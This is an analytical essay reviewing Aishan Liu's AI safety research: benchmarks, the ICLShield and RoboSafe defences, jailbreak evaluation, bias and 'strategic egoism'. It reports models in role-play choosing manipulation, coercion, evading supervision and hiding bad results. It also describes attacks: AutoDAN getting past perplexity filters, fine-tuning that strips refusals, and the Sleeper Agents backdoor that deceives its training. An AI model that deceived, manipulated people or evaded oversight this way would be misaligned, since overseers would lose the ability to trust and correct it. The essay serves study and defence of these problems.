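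The benchmark is also limited by its use of a simulator, and Liu and colleagues left tests on physical robots to future work. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes benchmarks of this type as mostly set in simulated households rather than realistic settings.

Newer versions have superseded most of the models in these three evaluations, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models, Grok-2, Qwen2-VL, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The percentages describe models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence of which company's current model is safest.

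### Two defences

Liu's group has also worked on defences that operate while a model is in use. The two below require no retraining, so people can apply them to models they did not build.

The first concerns the worked examples that users often put in a prompt to show a language model what to do, a technique known as in-context learning. If the examples come from a shared template, someone may have planted a backdoor in them. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, propose that the model picks up two tasks from such a prompt, the user's and the attacker's. Let r be the weight the model gives to the user's task divided by the weight it gives to the attacker's. They derive an upper limit on the attack's chance of success:

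chance of success ≤ 1 / (1 + r)

If the attacker's task has four times the weight of the user's, r is 0.25 and the limit is 80%. If each additional clean example favours the user's task by a factor of 1.5, six of them multiply r by about 11.4, and the limit falls to 26%. The derivation explains why clean examples should help better than it predicts how much, because it assumes, among other things, that the model performs the selected task perfectly.

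*ICLShield* adds examples from a trusted collection to the suspect prompt, without needing to know the trigger. It chooses half of them for their similarity in meaning to the prompt, and the other half because the model, given that prompt, assigns the highest probability to their correct answers. In the researchers' tests, six examples gave a good balance between protection and prompt length.

Across 11 open models and several kinds of task, the method lowered attack success rates by an average of 29.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 and 3.1 for two older defences. On a sentiment test using short texts, LLaMA-2-7B's attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 33.1% with no loss of ordinary accuracy. OPT-66B's ordinary accuracy, however, dropped from 87.6% to 68.6%, and the attack still worked 76.4% of the time. On a test of sorting news articles by topic, the method reduced four models' average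 accuracy from 70.7% to 58.5%.

Ren and colleagues also report large relative reductions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but the attack had rarely worked on those models. On the sentiment test, its success rate against GPT-4o fell from 7.2% to 3.9%. The method is also limited because it needs a trusted collection, and a user who has one could throw the doubtful examples away instead. The defence is therefore most useful when an application supplies examples that the user can't remove.

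*RoboSafe* (2025), by Le Wang, Zonghao Ying, Aishan Liu and colleagues, puts a second model, the guardrail, between a robot's planner and its movements. It addresses two kinds of danger that are easy to miss in an instruction. Turning on a microwave is normally safe but becomes dangerous if there is a fork inside. Turning on a stove is also normal, but someone has to turn it off again. The system works as follows:

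1. At the start of a task, the guardrail reads the instruction and writes rules about the order of actions. A rule might require the robot to turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on.
2. Before each action, a program compares the robot's recent actions with these rules. If the robot has broken one, the program inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan.
3. The guardrail lists the objects it can see and their relevant properties, such as sharpness. It retrieves the three most relevant earlier cases from its memory and uses them to write safety conditions for the next action as short pieces of Python code.
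4. The computer runs the code and blocks the action if any condition detects a danger.
5. The system adds the case to its memory, provided the code ran without an error.

The final check runs as code, so it is repeatable and easy for a person to inspect. The rules can still be wrong, because a language model writes them and may overlook an object. A wrong rule can also run without an error, so mistakes could build up in the memory.

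The researchers tested three types of agent, all running on GPT-4o, on tasks from *SafeAgentBench* (2024), another benchmark of household hazards. Without a guardrail, the agents carried out 84.1% of the hazardous instructions. With *RoboSafe*, they carried out 4.8%, or 5.2% when the researchers added a jailbreak. The abstract reports a 36.8% reduction in risk, but this is relative to the best rival, ThinkSafe, which allowed 7.6%, a difference of 2.8 percentage points.

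The results on safe instructions are stronger evidence for the method. Agents completed 96.2% of these instructions without a guardrail, 89.0% with *RoboSafe* and only 24.1% with ThinkSafe, which also blocked most harmless tasks. Long tasks remained difficult even with *RoboSafe*, which raised the share with a safe plan from 10.0% to only 36.7%.

The researchers report that an action took 0.15 seconds with the guardrail's check and 0.13 seconds without it. The increase is so small that it probably excludes the time the guardrail needs to examine the scene and write its rules. They also tried *RoboSafe* on a small robot arm, where it stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block on a figure. These two tasks show that the system can work on hardware, but they are too few to show how often it would fail.

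### Are jailbreak results comparable?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (earlier titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*) that progress in this area is hard to measure. In earlier work on images, researchers agreed on a limit to the attacker's changes and could count wrong labels, but a jailbreak can be any text, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Human experts still find stronger jailbreaks than automated searches do, so a low attack success rate may only mean that the researchers tried weak attacks. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to repeat.

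*SafeBench* answers part of this criticism by comparing its jury's judgements with people's. But the five jurors were also among the ten models that helped to choose the risks and write the requests, so the test may share their blind spots. The DeepSeek study has more human checking, though its automatic judge still counted gibberish as safe. One of its comparison models was "Hunyuan-turbo-latest", a name that can refer to a different model whenever the company updates it. *AGENTSAFE* relies on GPT-4 to judge plans, but it also runs them in a simulator, which provides a second measurement that doesn't depend on judging the text.

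None of the three benchmarks solves the problem of weak attacks, since each uses a fixed collection of requests or known jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues likewise tested their defence against two existing attacks, and *RoboSafe* tested its defence against one existing jailbreak. An attacker who knew how the defence worked might do better.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the reply that older problems were easier to measure because they were artificial, and that researchers are now dealing with real threats. Another reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average but point out that most models still produce harmful output under some attacks. They also think it is worthwhile to demonstrate an attack when the potential harm is clear, even if nobody can measure it precisely. On that view, Liu's benchmarks are good evidence that the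 tested models had serious weaknesses, but weak evidence for ranking models whose scores are close.

Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrower, clearly defined problems when the goal is scientific understanding. Some of Liu's recent work on driving comes closer to this. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present an expanded version of the 2024 *LanEvil* benchmark, covering 14 natural effects that can confuse a car, such as shadows, reflections and tyre marks. The problem is more clearly defined because there is no attacker and a lane has a correct position. Using 94 simulated scenes and 50,292 test images, they found that these effects lowered the accuracy of conventional lane detectors by 5.27% on average, with shadows causing the largest drop, 7.20%. In simulated drives, the effects also led to wrong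 decisions and accidents.

The expansion adds 41,855 questions and answers to test driving systems that respond in words. Zhang and colleagues used a GPT model to score these systems, and the score fell by 2.03%. The smaller drop does not mean that these systems cope better with shadows, because the two scores measure different things and the second again depends on a language model's judgement.

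## What Aishan Liu's writings count as AI safety

*SafeBench* and *AGENTSAFE* mainly test whether a model will help someone do harm. Elsewhere, Aishan Liu and co-authors use "safety" more broadly, to include factual errors, social bias and model theft. Almost all of these texts have several authors, so it is hard to tell which views are Liu's own.

### Personal and joint statements

Liu's clearest personal statement is on the homepage. There, Liu describes research "centered around AI Safety and Security" and hopes to narrow the gap between machine and human learning, but does not define safety or say what makes a system trustworthy.

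Part of the ambiguity comes from language. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety, which in English usually suggests protection from accidents, and security, which suggests protection from attackers. Chinese researchers can therefore discuss both biased models and hacked ones as problems of *anquan*.

In an early joint text, Aishan Liu's project team treated safety as one of several qualities that engineers can test. Beihang University's undated page for the project, AISafety, lists Xianglong Liu as the faculty member and Aishan Liu as a fourth-year doctoral student. The team argued that real-world use exposes weaknesses in AI systems because conditions vary so much. They planned standards for a model's functionality, safety and reliability, along with tools to trace how the model reaches a decision and find the defect when it goes wrong. They intended to demonstrate these on image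 classification, sentiment analysis and speech recognition.

Several Chinese articles in Liu's *Selected Publications* also have titles about testing. In 2020 Liu, Jiakai Wang and Xianglong Liu wrote 人工智能安全与评测 (*AI Safety and Evaluation*) and an article on quality criteria and test methods for machine-learning systems. A 2022 article with two further co-authors is about safety testing throughout a system's life cycle.

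Liu is also the first of six authors on the textbook 人工智能安全导论 (*Introduction to AI Security*), which the Publishing House of Electronics Industry published in 2025. Yuanfang Guo, the textbook's second author, led a 2025 survey of multimodal model safety that Liu coauthored.

The homepage, the project page, that survey and the two studies of bias and self-interest below contain no position on loss of human control, extinction, regulation or a pause in AI development. This absence is not evidence of Liu's view either way.

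### Seven risks of multimodal models

*Recent progress of the security research for multimodal large models* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviews seven kinds of risk and the proposed remedies. Liu is one of five equal first authors among 11 authors from eight institutions, and a committee of the China Society of Image and Graphics organised the writing. The list of risks is therefore better evidence of what this group agreed on than of Liu's personal priorities.

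| Risk | What goes wrong | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | Small changes to an image or text cause a wrong answer | Detect or rework suspicious inputs; adversarial training |
| Jailbreaks | Images and prompts get round the model's refusals | Check inputs and outputs; further safety training |
| Backdoors | A trigger activates behaviour that an attacker planted | Filter training data; remove the trigger's effect; check answers during use |
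| Copyright theft | Someone copies or sells a model without permission | Put a watermark in the model or its output |
| Hallucination | The output contradicts the facts or the input | Better data; stronger image processing; human feedback |
| Poor generalisation | The model copes badly with new tasks, styles or types of input | Give examples in the prompt; have the model identify the style first |
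| Bias | The model treats people differently by gender, race or age | Rebalance the data; reward fairness in training; adjust the output |

The first four risks involve an attacker or a thief, but the last three can arise in ordinary use. In one example of hallucination, a model describing a photograph of two boys in a river adds a football that isn't there and places the Yarlung Zangbo, a river in Tibet, in the Arctic. On this view, a model is unsafe if people can't rely on it, even if no one has tampered with it.

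Such a broad definition makes it harder to set priorities. Guo and colleagues do not rank the seven risks, although an imaginary football is less serious than instructions for a bomb. The list is also incomplete. In their introduction, they mention a major ChatGPT outage and Samsung employees who leaked confidential chip code by entering it into ChatGPT, but neither incident fits well into any of the seven categories. They also describe poor generalisation as a problem specific to multimodal models, although Liu's own work on robustness shows that earlier networks had it too.

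### How well the remedies work

There are known ways around several of the remedies. One defence against adversarial text measures perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts the wording. It works because automated attacks often produce gibberish. But Guo and colleagues also describe *AutoDAN*, an attack that gets past this filter by producing readable text. Another defence, *SmoothLLM*, makes several altered copies of a prompt, runs them all and follows the majority result. This can break an attack that depends on exact wording, but the model has to process every copy.

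Guo and colleagues consider checks on inputs and outputs the more flexible defense against jailbreaks, and further training the more effective one in the long run. But further training can also remove safeguards. They cite one study in which training on 100 harmful examples for less than an hour on a single graphics processor made a model much easier to jailbreak, and another in which retraining reduced the refusal rate to below 1%. This is a serious limitation for open models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

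A model's owner can watermark it by hiding a mark in its weights, but must be able to inspect the weights to find the mark, which is impossible if a thief only offers the model as an online service. Alternatively, the owner can train the model to give unusual answers to certain secret inputs, then try those inputs on the suspected copy. This works through an online service, but the protection weakens if the inputs leak. It is also a protective use of backdoors, which Liu has often studied as attacks.

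Guo and colleagues report that no general defence against backdoors exists yet and that new defences are urgently needed. One of the hardest cases they describe is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers trained a model to reason in a hidden scratchpad about how to deceive its training process. The backdoor survived three kinds of safety training, though a later defence called *BEEAR* greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate. This case is close to the worry that a model might deceive its developers, but Guo and colleagues classify it as an attack in which the deception is planted from outside.

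In their conclusion, they suggest developing better backdoor defences and studying whether attacks on images carry over to other types of input, such as speech, but they set no detailed research agenda. They also warn that a general model may be unreliable in a specialist field unless someone adapts it first.

An earlier survey, *面向大语言模型的越狱攻击与防御综述* (*A Review of Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, September 2024), makes a stronger case for better evaluation. Liang, He and colleagues, with Liu as third author, argued that the lack of a thorough evaluation framework had held back the development of defences. They reviewed protections from training through to deployment and hoped to guide the development of "more secure, trustworthy, and ethically aligned" models. Ethical alignment is a wider aim than keeping attackers out, though the survey is about jailbreaks.

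### Gender bias

Bias is the non-adversarial risk that Liu has studied most. *Selected Publications* lists at least seven papers on fairness or social bias from 2023 to 2025. *GenderBias-VL* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a multimodal model gives a different answer about a person's occupation when only the person's gender changes.

The test is based on individual fairness, the principle that a model must treat similar people alike. Many earlier tests compared average results for women and men. Averages can hide discrimination, because a model that is biased against women in some occupations and against men in others may look fair overall.

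Xiao and colleagues first used an image generator to create pictures of people at work, and an image editor to change each person's apparent gender while keeping most other details. They used automatic filters to remove pictures that did not show exactly one person or left the intended gender unclear. They then used US labour statistics to pair similar occupations, one held mostly by men and one mostly by women, such as chief executive and executive secretary. Finally, they asked each model which of the two occupations a picture showed. The benchmark has 34,581 pairs of questions, covering 177 occupations in 486 pairings.

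For each occupation, the researchers calculated how much more likely the model was to choose the correct answer when the person appeared male. Call this difference b. The bias for a pairing is then

bias = ½ × (b for the male-dominated job − b for the female-dominated job)

Suppose a model recognises a surgeon with 80% probability if the person looks male and 60% if the person looks female, so b is 20 percentage points. For a surgical technologist the figures are 50% and 60%, so b is −10 points. The bias is half of 20 − (−10), or 15 points. A positive result means the model associates the male-dominated job more strongly with men.

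Across 15 open models, the average size of the bias was 3.09 points, but it was much larger in some pairings, reaching up to 37.3 points for dentist and dental hygienist and 34.0 for chief executive and executive secretary. The biases generally followed real employment patterns, with an average correlation of 0.68. In one exception, InstructBLIP treated "financial manager", a job held mostly by women in the US statistics, as the more masculine job in eight of ten pairings.

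Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to be more biased, which they consider probably inevitable because models learn from a biased world. Their figures do not fully support that conclusion. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a bias of only 1.85 points, but its accuracy was 52%, close to guessing, and changed by 96 points when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. The model was mostly choosing by position, so changing the gender could have little effect. Greater accuracy also doesn't have to bring a fixed amount of bias, since InstructBLIP and InternLM-XComposer2 were both about 78% accurate but had biases of 4.1 and 6.3 points. In a smaller test on ten of the most biased pairings, GPT-4o combined accuracy with low bias better than any other model, while Gemini-Pro was nearly three times as biased.

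Xiao and colleagues also suggest that the bias comes largely from the language model at the centre of these systems. When they changed gender only in the picture or only in the question, the resulting biases were similar, with an average correlation of 0.77. The separate image-recognition components were more biased than the complete models, but not for the same pairings. If Xiao and colleagues are right, replacing the image component alone would probably not remove the bias.

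The researchers acknowledge that their generated images may contain biases of their own. The test also covers only two genders, and its results may not apply to other countries because it relies on US statistics.

### Self-interested choices

*Uncovering Strategic Egoism Behaviors in Large Language Models* extends safety to a model's own choices. Liu is the second author of this 2025 study, in which Zhang and colleagues define strategic egoism as a tendency to follow explicit procedural rules but put personal or short-term rewards first, disregarding social responsibility and other people's welfare. The test does not quite match this definition, because it counts getting round the rules as one of six kinds of egoism.

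The test has 160 workplace scenarios, divided equally between education, markets, government, business and healthcare. Each gives the model a role, an incentive, some rules and a possible drawback to following them. For example, a human resources employee who checks compliance carefully might work more slowly and miss a pay rise. The model chooses one of seven actions. Zhang and colleagues based the six egoistic options on psychological research into human traits such as narcissism and psychopathy.

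The table shows how often seven models chose each action on average.

| Action | Example | Share of choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and coercion | Intimidating someone | 22.9 |
| Rule circumvention | Evading supervision | 20.2 |
| Harmful trade-offs | Neglecting safety | 8.8 |
| Selective disclosure | Hiding bad results | 3.8 |
| Unfair allocation | Favouring friends | 13.2 |
| Undermining collaboration | Shifting blame | 0.4 |
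| Non-egoistic alternative | Following the rules | 30.9 |

The models chose an egoistic action 69.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, 87.5%, and Llama 3.1 405B the lowest, 51.3%. Zhang and colleagues describe egoism as pervasive in these models, but they don't compare the rates with chance. Since six of the seven options are egoistic, a model choosing at random would pick an egoistic one 85.7% of the time. Every model except Gemini did so less often than that, and the non-egoistic option was the most common single choice on average. The results are still poor, because a well-behaved model should choose the non-egoistic option nearly every time, but the 69.1% rate is weaker evidence of a preference for selfishness than it first appears.

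The order of the answers may also affect the results, as it did in *GenderBias-VL*. The non-egoistic option is G in every scenario, so a model that tends to pick answers near the top of a list would look more selfish than it is.

Zhang and colleagues also found that more egoistic models tended to produce more toxic language, and suggest that egoism may underlie wider problems with a model's behaviour. The result is tentative because it is based on only seven models. Gemini and GLM-4.5-Flash had the two highest scores on both measures, but the pattern is less clear among the rest. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, was less egoistic than Qwen2.5-72B but more toxic. Even a reliable correlation would not show that egoism causes toxic language.

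The experiment does not test whether a model has a lasting goal. Each answer is a single choice in a role the prompt assigns, and the pay rise goes to the character. A model could choose the selfish action because it fits the character, or because the model has misunderstood the task. To show that a model has a lasting goal, researchers would need to see it pursue the same aim across different tasks, including when nobody suggests that aim and when pursuing it makes the assigned task harder. Zhang and colleagues plan to add tests in which models act as agents and more human checks of the benchmark.
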